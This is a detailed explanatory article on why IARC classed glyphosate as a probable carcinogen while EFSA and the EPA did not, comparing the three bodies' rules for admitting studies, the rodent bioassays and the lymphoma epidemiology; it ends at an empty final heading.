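# Why IARC, EFSA and the EPA reached opposite verdicts on glyphosate and cancer

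## Glyphosate, the three bodies and their verdicts

Glyphosate is a herbicide that kills almost any plant by blocking an enzyme that plants need to grow and mammals do not have. Farmers, foresters, road crews and gardeners spray it in at least 130 countries, and its best-known brand is Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it unlikely to cause cancer in people, and in September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed with EFSA. The three bodies had reviewed largely the same evidence. The dispute continues, and Gillam (2026) reported in September, in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, that the EPA and the US health department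 were widening another review.

### The chemical and the people it reaches

Chemists first made glyphosate in 1950 as a possible drug. Nobody discovered that it kills weeds until 1970, according to IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), which contains the agency's glyphosate review. It went on sale in the United States in 1974. Because it would also kill crops, farmers sprayed it after the harvest or between rows of trees and vines. Around 1996, seed companies began to sell soybeans, cotton and maize engineered to survive it, so farmers could spray the whole field while the crop was growing.

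EPA's *Revised Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2017) reports that Americans used about 1.4 million pounds of glyphosate in 1974, 40 million in 1995 and between 280 and 290 million (some 130,000 tonnes) in 2014, nine-tenths of it on farms. World production had reached about 720,000 tonnes by 2012. EPA staff think most of the American growth came from existing users spraying more on roughly the same land. This matters for the human evidence because several of the main studies of farmers recruited their subjects before the growth.

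Glyphosate herbicides are mixtures. Manufacturers turn glyphosate into a water-soluble salt and add surfactants, soap-like substances that help the liquid get into a leaf. More than 750 such products were on the US market by 2010. Toxicologists therefore distinguish technical glyphosate, the nearly pure active ingredient, from a glyphosate-based herbicide (GBH), the product as sold. Most of the animal tests that regulators require use technical glyphosate, while every farmer in the human studies used a GBH.

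Workers who mix and load the concentrate can receive the largest doses. EPA staff estimate that a worker without protective equipment, handling glyphosate for large farms at the highest permitted rate, receives between 0.03 and 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Their estimate for the person who then drives the sprayer is 0.02 to 0.03. Outside work, the EPA considers children aged one to two the most exposed, because they eat and drink residues and put their hands in their mouths after playing on treated ground. The high-end estimate for them is 0.47 milligrams per kilogram per day. All these figures come from models whose assumptions tend to be cautious.

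Urine measurements are less clear-cut. Acquavella and colleagues, whose work IARC reviewed, tested 48 American farmers and their families on the day of spraying. They found glyphosate in 60% of the farmers' samples, 12% of the children's and 4% of the spouses'. Curwin and colleagues found no significant difference between farm and non-farm families in Iowa, presumably because both were exposed to glyphosate from sources other than the field. Bystanders can have higher levels than farmers. People living near Colombian coca fields that the authorities sprayed from the air averaged 7.6 micrograms per litre, compared with 3.2 for Acquavella's farmers. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an ordinary mean and the second is a geometric mean, which extreme values raise less. Consumers are exposed to glyphosate mainly through cereals, and European monitoring in 2007 found residues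 in 9.5% of cereal samples.

### Hazard, risk and the kinds of evidence

Hazard is an agent's capacity to cause harm at some exposure, while risk is the likelihood and size of harm at the exposures people actually have. Caustic soda's hazard is that it can burn through skin, but the risk to a toddler is far lower when it is kept in a locked cupboard than under the kitchen sink. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2006), which governed the glyphosate review, working groups name cancer hazards even where the present risk is very low, because new uses could raise it.

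Reviewers use three kinds of evidence to judge whether a chemical causes cancer: studies of people, studies of animals, and mechanistic studies, which look for the biological steps by which a tumour might start. They assess the studies of each kind as a group. In one type of mechanistic study, a laboratory adds glyphosate to human blood cells and counts the broken chromosomes. Damage to DNA or chromosomes is called genotoxicity.

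Studies of people come in two main designs. In a cohort study, researchers record what a large group of healthy people are exposed to and then track who falls ill. The key cohort in this dispute is the Agricultural Health Study (AHS), which enrolled more than 50,000 farmers and other pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina. A case-control study starts with patients, here mostly people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), a group of blood cancers, and compares their past pesticide use with that of similar people without the disease. This design yields many cases quickly, which helps with an uncommon cancer, but it usually depends on what people remember spraying years before.

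Both designs produce a number that compares the two groups. If 2 in every 1,000 non-users and 3 in every 1,000 users develop lymphoma, the relative risk is 1.5. (Case-control studies give an odds ratio, which is nearly the same for a rare disease.) Each estimate has a confidence interval, conventionally set at 95%, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the study has not ruled out that the chemical makes no difference. For NHL, IARC cites a relative risk of 1.1 from the AHS, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9, and an odds ratio of 2.1 from a large American case-control study, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.0. The first estimate suggests little or no added risk and the second roughly a doubling, but the intervals overlap between 1.1 and 1.9, so a modest true effect would be compatible with both.

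The animal evidence comes from rodent bioassays, in which a laboratory feeds the chemical to groups of mice or rats at several doses for most of their lives, keeps one group free of it, and then counts the tumours. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who helped produce the European assessment, list the bioassays behind it in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). The oldest mouse study on their list, by Knezevich and Hogan in 1983, ran for two years at daily doses of 0, 157, 814 and 4,841 milligrams per kilogram. The top dose is about 700 times the EPA's highest estimate for an unprotected worker. Laboratories use such high doses because groups of a few dozen animals are too small to reveal a rare effect at everyday doses. The three bodies disagreed about how relevant tumours at these doses are to farmers.

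### The bodies and what each concluded

IARC has no regulatory power. Its staff choose which agents to review, based on human exposure and some suspicion that they cause cancer. For each volume of its *Monographs*, the agency convenes a working group of outside scientists to evaluate the agents, which meets in Lyon for about a week. Subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms first revise drafts that members prepared beforehand, and then the whole group decides the evaluations. IARC aims for consensus, which it defines as broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity.

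The Monograph 112 meeting ran from 3 to 10 March 2015 and evaluated glyphosate and four insecticides. IARC (2015) counted 17 experts from 11 countries. The list of participants that IARC later printed has 18 members, two of whom could not attend, and one "invited specialist", who could advise but took no part in the evaluations. The list matches the figure of 17 if the specialist is counted. Members serve as individual scientists and do not represent their employers. One member, Matthew Martin, worked at the EPA's centre for computational toxicology, and another, Frank Le Curieux, worked at the European Chemicals Agency. Jesudoss Rowland, an official from the EPA's pesticide office, attended as a representative and had no say in the outcome.

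IARC announced on 20 March 2015 that it had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A)". Its working group had found limited evidence of cancer in humans, which in IARC's terms meant that an association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma could credibly be causal, but that chance, bias or confounding (the influence of some other factor, such as a second pesticide) remained possible. The group had found sufficient evidence in animals, meaning that it considered a causal link established. It also judged the evidence strong for both genotoxicity and oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that can damage cells. *The Lancet Oncology* published a summary with a short rationale the same day, and IARC's *Glyphosate Monograph now available* (2015) announced the release of the full text on 29 July.

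A Group 2A listing has no legal effect by itself. IARC does not recommend regulations, leaving those decisions to governments. However, governments read the list, and EPA staff noted that France and Sweden had considered bans because of it.

EFSA reviewed glyphosate as part of the EU's legal process for renewing pesticide approvals. A pesticide ingredient may stay on the European market only while it is on the EU's list of approved substances, and approval expires. When glyphosate came up for renewal, the manufacturers submitted a dossier of studies to Germany, whose Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) drafted the health assessment. EFSA scientists and experts from the other member states then reviewed the draft. IARC published its verdict during this process, so the European Commission asked EFSA to take it into account.

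EFSA published its *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015) in November of that year. Its public announcement, *Glyphosate*, summarizes the finding as "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". All but one of the member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer in people. The reviewers also thought it unlikely to be genotoxic, and they proposed no cancer classification under EU law. They set limits on exposure, including an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for consumers and a ceiling of 0.1 for people who work with the product. The Commission uses EFSA's conclusion to decide whether the ingredient stays approved, and each member state then reassesses the products sold on its territory.

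In the United States, the EPA both assesses pesticides and decides whether they may be sold. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act requires it to review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, and it opened the current review of glyphosate in 2009. Scientists in its Office of Pesticide Programs assess published research and the studies that companies holding registrations must submit. An outside Scientific Advisory Panel comments on the result, but its advice isn't binding. The EPA uses the cancer finding in a wider risk assessment, which informs its decision on whether the product may stay on sale and what its label must require. A farmer who ignores the label breaks federal law.

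The Office of Pesticide Programs published its cancer assessment in September 2016 and a revised version on 12 December 2017, after the advisory panel had reported and new results from the AHS had appeared. In both it classified glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", as an internal EPA committee had in 2015. Of the three bodies, only the EPA had changed its own position decades before it disagreed with IARC. In 1985 its reviewers called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen because of kidney tumours in male mice. A year later the advisory panel found those data equivocal and recommended "not classifiable". In 1991, with two more rat studies available, an EPA committee moved to "evidence of non-carcinogenicity for humans".

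### The category scales

The three bodies classified glyphosate on different scales. The table compares IARC's groups as of 2015 with the EU's legal categories and the descriptors in the EPA's 2005 guidelines. Tarazona and colleagues propose roughly this match between the first two columns, and the EPA's descriptors are placed by their wording. Bold type marks each body's classification of glyphosate.

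| IARC | European Union | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic to humans | Category 1A: known human carcinogen | Carcinogenic to humans |
| **Group 2A: probably carcinogenic to humans** | Category 1B: presumed human carcinogen | Likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic to humans | Category 2: suspected human carcinogen | Suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential |
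| Group 3: not classifiable | **No classification** | Inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential |
| Group 4: probably not carcinogenic to humans | (no separate category) | **Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans** |

The word "probably" in IARC's Group 2A does not stand for a numerical probability. IARC uses it only to mark stronger evidence than "possibly", and its groups rank how good the evidence is, regardless of how potent the chemical is. A farmer cannot learn from Group 2A whether glyphosate raises the chance of lymphoma slightly or by half.

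The EU scale has no category for a substance that reviewers believe to be harmless. A chemical is left unclassified whether the evidence is reassuring or there is too little of it. EFSA's reviewers therefore expressed their judgement of "unlikely" in words, separately from the classification, while the EPA's "not likely" is a formal category at the bottom of its scale.

Such disagreements are fairly common. Tarazona and colleagues compared the 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed and found equivalent classifications for about half. IARC was stricter in 11 cases, eight of them from its recent monographs, and the EU was stricter in 14. They caution that some of these differences only reflect the different dates of the assessments.

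### Four explanations

EFSA gave one explanation for the disagreement on the day it published its verdict, saying that its reviewers had seen studies that IARC had not. This seems plausible because IARC considers only evidence that is open to public scrutiny, while regulators also receive companies' unpublished reports. But it doesn't establish whether the extra studies would have changed IARC's conclusion.

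A rival explanation is that the bodies read much the same papers but disagreed about how much weight to give them, for example whether one large cohort study should count for more than several case-control studies that suggest the opposite.

The three bodies' opposite verdicts can't be fully explained by their having answered different questions, because EFSA's verdict, like IARC's, refers to hazard. Many commentators do give that explanation, which would allow all three to be right. They say that IARC judges hazard while regulators must judge risk. They also cite a difference in scope, since IARC assessed glyphosate together with the products that contain it, whereas the EPA confined its cancer assessment to the active ingredient.

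The last explanation is conflicts of interest. Manufacturers paid for most of the animal studies and have a great deal of money at stake. IARC's critics point to links between people around its review and the lawyers who sue those manufacturers.

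## Which studies each body admitted

EFSA's reviewers had cancer studies that IARC's working group did not take into account. These came from manufacturers' files, as did most of the animal studies that IARC used. The bodies differed in how much of those files they would accept and in what form.

### The admission rules

Under its *Preamble*, IARC may base a cancer evaluation only on studies that a journal has published or accepted and on data in publicly available government reports. A finished doctoral thesis can qualify in exceptional cases. The rule also applies to IARC's own pooled analyses, but it is looser for background facts such as production volumes. It predates the glyphosate evaluation, since an earlier edition of the *Preamble* had much the same rule. Companies also had notice, since IARC (2018) dates its public call for data to March 2014, a year before the meeting.

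Regulators start from registrant studies, which manufacturers pay for and submit to meet regulatory requirements. Most follow test guidelines that fix the species, the number of animals, the length of dosing and what the laboratory must measure. Most also follow Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for how laboratories run and document their work. According to Tarazona and colleagues, the EU reviewers read the full reports of these studies, together with the epidemiology, the peer-reviewed literature of the previous ten years and submissions from a public consultation.

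EPA staff combined the agency's own files with a literature search. In May 2016 they queried three databases and, after removing duplicates and adding one paper by hand, had 736 articles. Three staff members screened them independently. They discarded 657 as irrelevant and 27 as the wrong kind of document, such as letters and abstracts. Of the remaining 52 they used 42, including nine studies of people and two animal cancer studies. Staff had deliberately chosen search terms that excluded studies of fish, frogs, insects and other non-mammals, some of which IARC's working group considered.

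The EPA's files also lacked some of the studies that companies had produced. Its staff learned of some relevant studies only from the reviews by IARC, EFSA and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an international expert panel. They then asked the registrants for unsubmitted studies and received many of them. The staff never obtained the full reports for one animal study and 17 genotoxicity studies, so they worked from published summaries.

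### The rodent studies

Glyphosate has an unusually large number of rodent cancer studies, partly because manufacturers long had no effective legal way to share animal data. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate* that several companies therefore ran their own testing programmes and occasionally repeated a study when the guidelines changed.

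Few of the results were published in journals. Tarazona and colleagues found only one published study of the active ingredient, in which Chruscielska and colleagues gave it to rats in drinking water and saw no significant increase in tumours. Two other published studies tested glyphosate-based herbicides. In one, researchers applied a product to the skin of 20 mice per group for 32 weeks, and in the other, researchers gave a product to groups of 10 male and 10 female rats. IARC and EFSA both judged these two studies inadequate.

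IARC therefore depended on manufacturers' animal studies almost as heavily as the regulators did. It could admit six of them because government bodies had already described them in public documents. IARC took one mouse study and two rat studies from EPA papers of 1985 to 1991, and another mouse study and two more rat studies from the JMPR's 2004 evaluation. The published rat study brought IARC's total to seven. The EU reviewers had the original reports of all six industry studies, and they accepted five more as valid, two in mice and three in rats.

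The table covers the long-term studies of glyphosate in feed or drinking water. It leaves out a one-year rat study, which IARC noted was short. A dash means the study is not on that body's list, and "reviewed" means the EPA gave the study its own section.

| Study | IARC | EU | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mice** | | | |
| Reyna and Gordon, 1973 | – | – | Reviewed |
| Knezevich and Hogan, 1983 | Weighed | Valid | Reviewed |
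| Pavkov and Turnier, 1987 | – | – | Reviewed |
| Atkinson, 1993 | Weighed | Valid | Reviewed |
| Sugimoto, 1997 | Described only | Valid | Reviewed |
| Kumar, 2001 | Described only | Rejected | – |
| Wood, 2009 | Described only | Valid | Reviewed |
| **Rats** | | | |
| Lankas, 1981 | Weighed | Doses too low | Reviewed |
| Pavkov and Wyand, 1987 | – | – | Reviewed |
| Stout and Ruecker, 1990 | Weighed | Valid | Reviewed |
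| Atkinson, 1993 | Weighed | Valid | Reviewed |
| Suresh, 1996 | Described only | Valid | Reviewed |
| Bhide, 1997 | Described only | Rejected | – |
| Enomoto, 1997 | Described only | Valid | Reviewed |
| Chruscielska, 2000 | Weighed | Valid | – |
| Brammer, 2001 | Weighed | Valid | Reviewed |
| Wood, 2009 | Described only | Valid | Reviewed |

Nine participants in the IARC meeting counted the extra studies differently. In a 2016 commentary written with outside colleagues, they counted three in mice and two in rats. The additional mouse study is Kumar's, which the EU reviewers also had but rejected because a virus had probably infected the animals, including the untreated ones. The rat count is one lower than the EU's. The commentary does not name the two rat studies and gives its count tentatively, from an addendum to the German assessment, so the nine and their colleagues may have missed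 one.

The EU reviewers excluded Kumar's study. By IARC's description, the mice on the highest dose in that study had significantly more malignant lymphomas than the untreated mice, in both sexes. The exclusion mattered because one of the reviewers' main objections to the other mouse studies was that none had a significant result in that kind of comparison. Their reason for excluding it was reasonable, since some viruses cause lymphoma in mice, but an infection present in every group does not by itself explain why the most heavily dosed animals had more tumours.

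The report on Bhide's rat study gave neither a batch number nor a purity for the test substance, so Tarazona and colleagues say it is unclear what the laboratory tested.

### The industry data that IARC declined to use

Greim and colleagues published their review on 26 February 2015, five days before the IARC meeting opened. Helmut Greim was at the Technical University of Munich. His co-authors' affiliations included Monsanto, which originally patented glyphosate; ADAMA, another manufacturer; and the Glyphosate Task Force, the consortium that had applied for renewal in the EU.

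Greim and colleagues had obtained data from 14 long-term studies, nine in rats and five in mice. For each study, they published the doses, the main findings and a reliability score. An online supplement gave the tumour counts from the original reports, but the reports themselves stayed private. The EPA also devoted a section to each of 14 rodent studies. Only 11 studies are on both lists, so any one list may be incomplete.

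Seven of the 14 studies were new to IARC. Its working group described them in the monograph but declined to evaluate them, saying that the article and supplement gave too little information on matters such as statistical methods, choice of doses, weight gain, survival, tissue examination and the stability of glyphosate in the feed. It was reasonable to want these details. If the animals on the highest dose die early of something else, for example, they have less time to develop tumours, and a simple count will understate the effect.

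But the working group did not hold every study to that standard. It evaluated Lankas's 1981 rat study, which it knew from EPA documents, although it noted that it had no information on the animals' body weight or survival. Greim and colleagues had reported the deaths in every dose group for one of the rat studies that IARC declined to evaluate. For two others, they had reported tumours separately for animals that died early and animals killed at the end of the study.

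Government scientists had summarized Lankas's study, whereas people working for companies that sold glyphosate had chosen what to extract from the new reports. The monograph doesn't give this difference as its reason for caution, though it would be a sensible one. The EPA was less cautious and used Greim and colleagues' review for the one animal study whose full report it lacked.

### Completeness against checkability

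The regulators' rule has the large advantage of bringing in studies with dull results. Journals tend to favour striking results, but a company has to submit a required study whatever the outcome. A laboratory examines many tissues in both sexes of each species, so a large set of studies will contain some apparent increases in tumours by chance. Tarazona and colleagues argue that reviewers need to consider all the valid studies together to check whether similar ones repeat a finding. They also point out that the summaries IARC used were over a decade old.

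The EPA's experience weakens this argument a little. A regulator's collection of studies can only be as complete as what companies submit, and the EPA had regulated glyphosate for four decades before it asked for the missing studies.

Regulators also trust guideline studies more. In the scoring system that Greim and colleagues used, a study earns the top mark by following Good Laboratory Practice and the appropriate guideline. The 2016 commentary objected that compliance does not guarantee a sound design or good statistics. It added that the required tests are a minimum for putting a pesticide on the market, and that academic laboratories often study questions for which no guideline exists. The inventory supports the first objection, since Kumar's and Bhide's studies both followed OECD guidelines, the international standard, and the EU reviewers rejected both. Those rejections also show that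 the reviewers did not accept a study just because it followed a guideline.

IARC's rule is meant to let outsiders check the evaluation, and anyone can redo the statistics from the tumour counts in its monograph. In 2015 nobody outside the process could do the same with the full file behind EFSA's verdict. The commentary criticised the German assessment for blacking out nearly all its references, even to published papers, and for naming no authors. A regulator can reply that its scientists see far more of a study than a journal's referees usually do, including results for individual animals.

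IARC's practice also falls short of its ideal. Readers could check the working group's arithmetic on the six industry studies but could not compare the EPA's and JMPR's summaries with the original reports. Neither rule gave the public both a complete set of studies and the means to check it. A regulator could provide both by demanding every study and publishing it, and European courts and legislators have since moved in that direction.

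### The fight over access in Europe

In 2014 Anthony Tweedale, an environmental consultant, asked EFSA for two studies on pregnant rabbits that reviewers had used to set glyphosate's acceptable daily intake. In March 2016 four Green members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for the cancer studies, citing the disagreement with IARC. EFSA gave the politicians partial access to 75 unpublished studies, including raw data, but withheld the parts on "material, experimental conditions and methods" and on "results and discussion" (Morvillo 2019, *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*). According to *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information* (Burchi 2019), the resulting lawsuit was over those parts of 12 studies.

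A toxicologist would need those parts to judge whether a laboratory had done its work properly. EFSA argued that releasing them would harm companies that had invested heavily in the research, and that nobody needed them to verify its assessment. It considered its earlier disclosures enough to satisfy the public's interest.

The EU's General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019, in Tweedale's case and in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). EU institutions may normally withhold a document to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. But under a separate regulation, based on the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, that public interest automatically exists when the information "relates to emissions into the environment", and institutions may not weigh it against business secrets. The court therefore had to decide whether a laboratory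 study of rabbits or rats relates to emissions.

EFSA read the phrase narrowly, as covering what enters the environment, how much of it, when and where. The court held that it also covers the effects, and that pesticides are by nature released into the environment. EFSA objected that laboratory conditions do not resemble normal use, but the judges, as Morvillo explains, thought an experiment's purpose mattered more than its conditions. They made an exception for studies of doses well above the authorized maximum. They did not apply it to the glyphosate studies, even though some of the mice had received thousands of milligrams per kilogram a day. EFSA responded mildly, welcoming the "orientation" that the ruling gave, according to FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019).

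The European Commission had already proposed new transparency rules in April 2018, partly in response to a citizens' petition against glyphosate, and the EU adopted them in June 2019 as Regulation 2019/1381. For applications made from 27 March 2021, EFSA must publish the supporting studies early in its assessment, except for details it accepts as confidential. Companies must also notify EFSA of studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to withhold unfavourable results.

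In August 2026, the EPA published a list of the literature it had found for its next glyphosate risk assessment, including work since 2017, and invited the public to suggest more (EPA, 2026). It asked commenters to supply each complete study with its underlying data, or clear directions for obtaining them. This request goes further than IARC's rule, which a journal article can satisfy without raw data.

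### How much the admission rules explain

The mouse studies that IARC did not weigh mostly support its conclusion, which suggests that missing studies were not the main reason for the split. The 2016 commentary lists several significant results from trend tests, which check whether tumours increase with dose across all the groups of a study. These results were for kidney tumours in Sugimoto's and Kumar's studies, a cancer of the blood vessels in Sugimoto's, and malignant lymphoma in Sugimoto's and Wood's.

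The EU side acknowledges most of these trends. Tarazona and colleagues report that each of the three tumour types had a significant trend in two of the four mouse studies they considered valid. They attribute the trends to chance or to the general toxicity of very high doses. Given how it treated trends, IARC's working group would probably have found the full set of mouse studies more worrying than the two it used.

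The three extra rat studies support the regulators' conclusion. The EU reviewers reported no significant trends in any of them, which makes the scattered benign tumours in the older rat studies look more like chance. Admitting all the studies would therefore have strengthened IARC's case in mice but weakened it in rats.

The EPA's history is better evidence that the extra studies did not cause its disagreement with IARC. The committee that cleared glyphosate in 1991 had the mouse study and the two rat studies that IARC later took from EPA papers. The 2015 committee also reached its verdict before the agency asked companies for the studies it lacked.

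Which studies were admitted probably matters more for genotoxicity. A 2013 review by Kier and Kirkland included summaries of 66 unpublished regulatory studies. IARC excluded all 66 because they were neither published research nor public government data and the summaries lacked detail. The German institute that drafted the EU assessment gave considerable weight to such unpublished tests, most of which had found no genetic damage.

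The rules on which studies to admit explain very little of the disagreement over the human evidence. Leaving aside newer results from the Agricultural Health Study, which were still unpublished in March 2015, Tarazona and colleagues say that EFSA reassessed the same epidemiology that IARC had reviewed. IARC called that evidence "limited", while most of the EU's experts called it "very limited" and insufficient to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

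## Studies of exposed people

The agencies disagree about the human evidence for one disease, non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). EPA staff saw no sign of a link between glyphosate and solid tumours, leukaemia or Hodgkin lymphoma, and noted that IARC and EFSA had seen none either, although there were only one or two studies of most of these cancers. There were six main studies of NHL.

### The six lymphoma studies

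Five of the six are case-control studies, two from Sweden and one each from the American Midwest, Canada and France. The sixth, the Agricultural Health Study (AHS), is the only cohort study. The table gives the estimates that EPA staff compiled, plus a second, higher estimate from the Midwest study. Each is an odds ratio or relative risk with its 95% confidence interval.

| Study | Any use of glyphosate | Heaviest use reported | Adjusted for other pesticides |
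|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2001 | 1.20 (0.83–1.74) | 2.12 (1.20–3.73), over 2 days a year | No |
| Sweden, 2002 | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) | – | Yes |
| Midwest, 2003 | 1.6 (0.9–2.8) or 2.1 (1.1–4.0) | – | Yes |
| AHS, first report | 1.1 (0.7–1.9) | 0.9 (0.5–1.6), top third against bottom third | Checked, little change |
| Sweden, 2008 | 1.51 (0.77–2.94) | 2.36 (1.04–5.37), over 10 days a year | For any use only |
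| France, 2009 | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) | – | No |

The Midwestern researchers pooled three earlier studies of men who had fallen ill between 1979 and 1986. They compared 650 men with NHL and 1,933 without it, adjusting for 47 pesticides at once. Ordinary regression gave an odds ratio of 2.1. A hierarchical model, which pulls each pesticide's estimate towards the value expected from earlier evidence, gave 1.6, with a confidence interval that included 1. EPA staff used the lower figure. Several of the agency's outside advisers on the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (2017) preferred the higher one because it is more comparable with the estimates from the other studies.

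*Cancer Incidence among Glyphosate-Exposed Pesticide Applicators in the Agricultural Health Study* (De Roos, Blair and colleagues, 2004) used questionnaires that 57,311 applicators in the AHS had filled in between 1993 and 1997, stating which pesticides they used, for how many years and on how many days a year. The researchers searched state cancer registries up to the end of 2001, a median follow-up of 6.7 years, and found 92 cases of NHL. The fifth of users with the most exposure, more than 108 days over their lifetime, had no higher risk than the fifth with the least, nine days or fewer (relative risk 0.9, 0.4–2.1).

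The IARC participants who criticised the German assessment in 2016 contrasted the 92 cases in the AHS with the 650 in the Midwest. That comparison makes the Midwestern study look more informative than it is, because only 36 of its 650 patients had used glyphosate, against 71 of the 92 in the AHS, and the AHS estimate has the narrower confidence interval. Geoffrey Kabat, a cancer epidemiologist writing for the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site, counts just 136 glyphosate users among the 2,836 patients in all five case-control studies.

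IARC also had two meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies into one estimate. Schinasi and Leon (2014), who both worked at IARC, covered 80 active ingredients in *Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma and Occupational Exposure to Agricultural Pesticide Chemical Groups* and estimated a relative risk of about 1.5 for glyphosate. The working group repeated the calculation with more fully adjusted inputs and got 1.3, with a lower limit of 1.03. When EPA staff pooled the six studies, their lower limit was 1.01. A small change in the results of any of the larger studies would have moved either lower limit below 1.

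### Which way the errors push

The main criticism of the case-control studies is recall bias. People with lymphoma have more reason than healthy people to think back over what they sprayed years ago. If they therefore report more use than healthy people with the same history, the odds ratio will be too high. Cohort researchers avoid this by asking about pesticide use before anyone falls ill.

One member of the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel looked for signs of recall bias in 18 studies by tallying the estimates for every pesticide, not only glyphosate. In the 12 studies where recall bias was possible, far more estimates were above 1 than below it. In the other six, all based on the AHS, the excess was much smaller. Colleagues replied that the same pattern would appear if pesticides do cause cancer and the AHS was poorly suited to detecting it. An earlier check on farmers' memories had found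 no recall bias, but two panel members reanalysed its data and reached opposite conclusions.

Relatives' memories may be less reliable than patients' own. In a Nebraska study of brain cancer, the odds ratio for the class of herbicides that includes glyphosate was 0.7 when patients answered for themselves and 3.4 when their next of kin did. Relatives also answered some of the questions in the Midwestern lymphoma study, though its researchers found that this made no significant difference.

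The Canadian and Swedish researchers may have worsened any recall bias by removing people who had used certain other pesticides from the group that had never used glyphosate. If patients over-report pesticide use in general, this removes more patients than healthy people from the comparison group and raises the odds ratio further. A panel member who simulated the effect found it could be considerable.

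Misclassification of exposure usually works in the opposite direction. If 3 in 1,000 users and 2 in 1,000 non-users develop lymphoma, the relative risk is 1.5. If a fifth of the people recorded as non-users actually spray, the rate in that group rises to 2.2 in 1,000 and the relative risk falls to 1.36. De Roos and colleagues cite a check in which AHS members answered the same questions twice. Agreement on whether they had used a given pesticide ranged from 70% to over 90%, but agreement on how long and how often they had used it was only 50 to 60%. Their analysis also left out use after enrolment, when glyphosate-resistant crops were spreading, so it placed some applicators in too low an exposure group.

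Too short a follow-up also pulls the estimate towards 1, because it misses cancers that exposure has started but that have not yet appeared. The 2008 Swedish study found an odds ratio of 1.11 for people who had first used glyphosate within the previous ten years and 2.26 for those who had started earlier. But the median follow-up of 6.7 years understates how long cancers had to develop in the AHS, because its members had used glyphosate for an average of about seven and a half years before they enrolled. Some panel members still thought this was too short, citing an estimate that lymphomas from low, long-lasting exposures take 15 to 20 years to appear. The AHS also excluded applicators who already had cancer when it began, which could hide an effect in the most susceptible people.

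The direction of bias from confounding is harder to determine. People who spray glyphosate tend to spray other pesticides too, some of which may cause lymphoma. EPA staff argued that this inflates the estimates, and in the 2008 Swedish study, adjusting for other pesticides lowered the odds ratio from 2.02 to 1.51. Their advisers objected that confounding can raise or lower the estimates. The staff also listed diesel fumes, solvents, farm animals and sunlight as possible confounders, none of which the six studies had taken into account. Farmers already had unusually high rates of lymphoma before glyphosate existed.

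The most likely errors in the case-control studies raise their estimates, while those in the first AHS report lower its estimate. Either a modest true effect or no effect could produce these results.

### Three verdicts on the same numbers

IARC's working group gave most weight to the case-control studies. The members who defended its decision in 2016 called these studies high-quality, pointed to the positive meta-analyses and thought the AHS was too short to settle the matter. IARC has stressed that people who used different products in different regions and periods showed similar increases in the same cancer. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the French study found no increase and the Canadian one found little except among frequent users. Even so, "limited evidence" describes these data quite well, because it requires only that a causal explanation be credible.

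Germany's BfR rated all the case-control studies "not reliable", partly because it said they lacked information on glyphosate exposure, smoking or previous illnesses. The 2016 critics replied that most of the publications do report these things. The EPA's compilation supports the critics in at least one case, since it shows that the Canadian researchers adjusted for medical history. EPA staff rated the 2008 Swedish study high, the same as the AHS, and the other four moderate.

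The experts who met at EFSA accepted that the association was statistically significant. According to Tarazona and colleagues, they discounted it because the studies had little statistical power and inconsistent results, and because they thought a cohort should count for more when a tumour is not rare. The last reason is debatable for NHL, which is diagnosed in about 20 in 100,000 Americans a year. That low rate is why a cohort of more than 50,000 people had yielded only 92 cases.

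EU law takes its definition of limited evidence from IARC, so both groups used the same definition. Yet most of EFSA's experts called the evidence "very limited", a level the definition does not include. BfR concluded that there was "no unequivocal evidence for a clear and strong association". Critics objected that this is the test for sufficient evidence, which IARC had never claimed. The objection has some merit, though an association can also be too doubtful to count as limited evidence. Tarazona and colleagues suggest that the two sides differed mainly in how seriously they took bias and chance, and that IARC's confidence in the animal and mechanistic results had made a causal reading of the human data seem more credible.

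EPA staff said that a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma "cannot be determined" from the available data. They could not rule out chance or bias, but IARC's definition of limited evidence includes the same reservation. EPA staff drew no conclusion because studies of similar quality conflicted, while IARC's group saw a credible association. The staff kept the "cannot be determined" wording in 2017, and a federal appeals court later found it hard to reconcile with their overall verdict of "not likely".

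The EPA's advisory panel also disagreed about whether these studies showed a link. Some members blamed recall bias for the positive results. They also argued that glyphosate would have to be some 100,000 times more potent in people than in rodents to cause cancer at farmers' doses. Others saw limited but suggestive evidence of a link and wanted the EPA to say so. All agreed that newer results from the AHS were needed, and the panel recommended that the agency ask the study's researchers whether they had any.

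### The unpublished update

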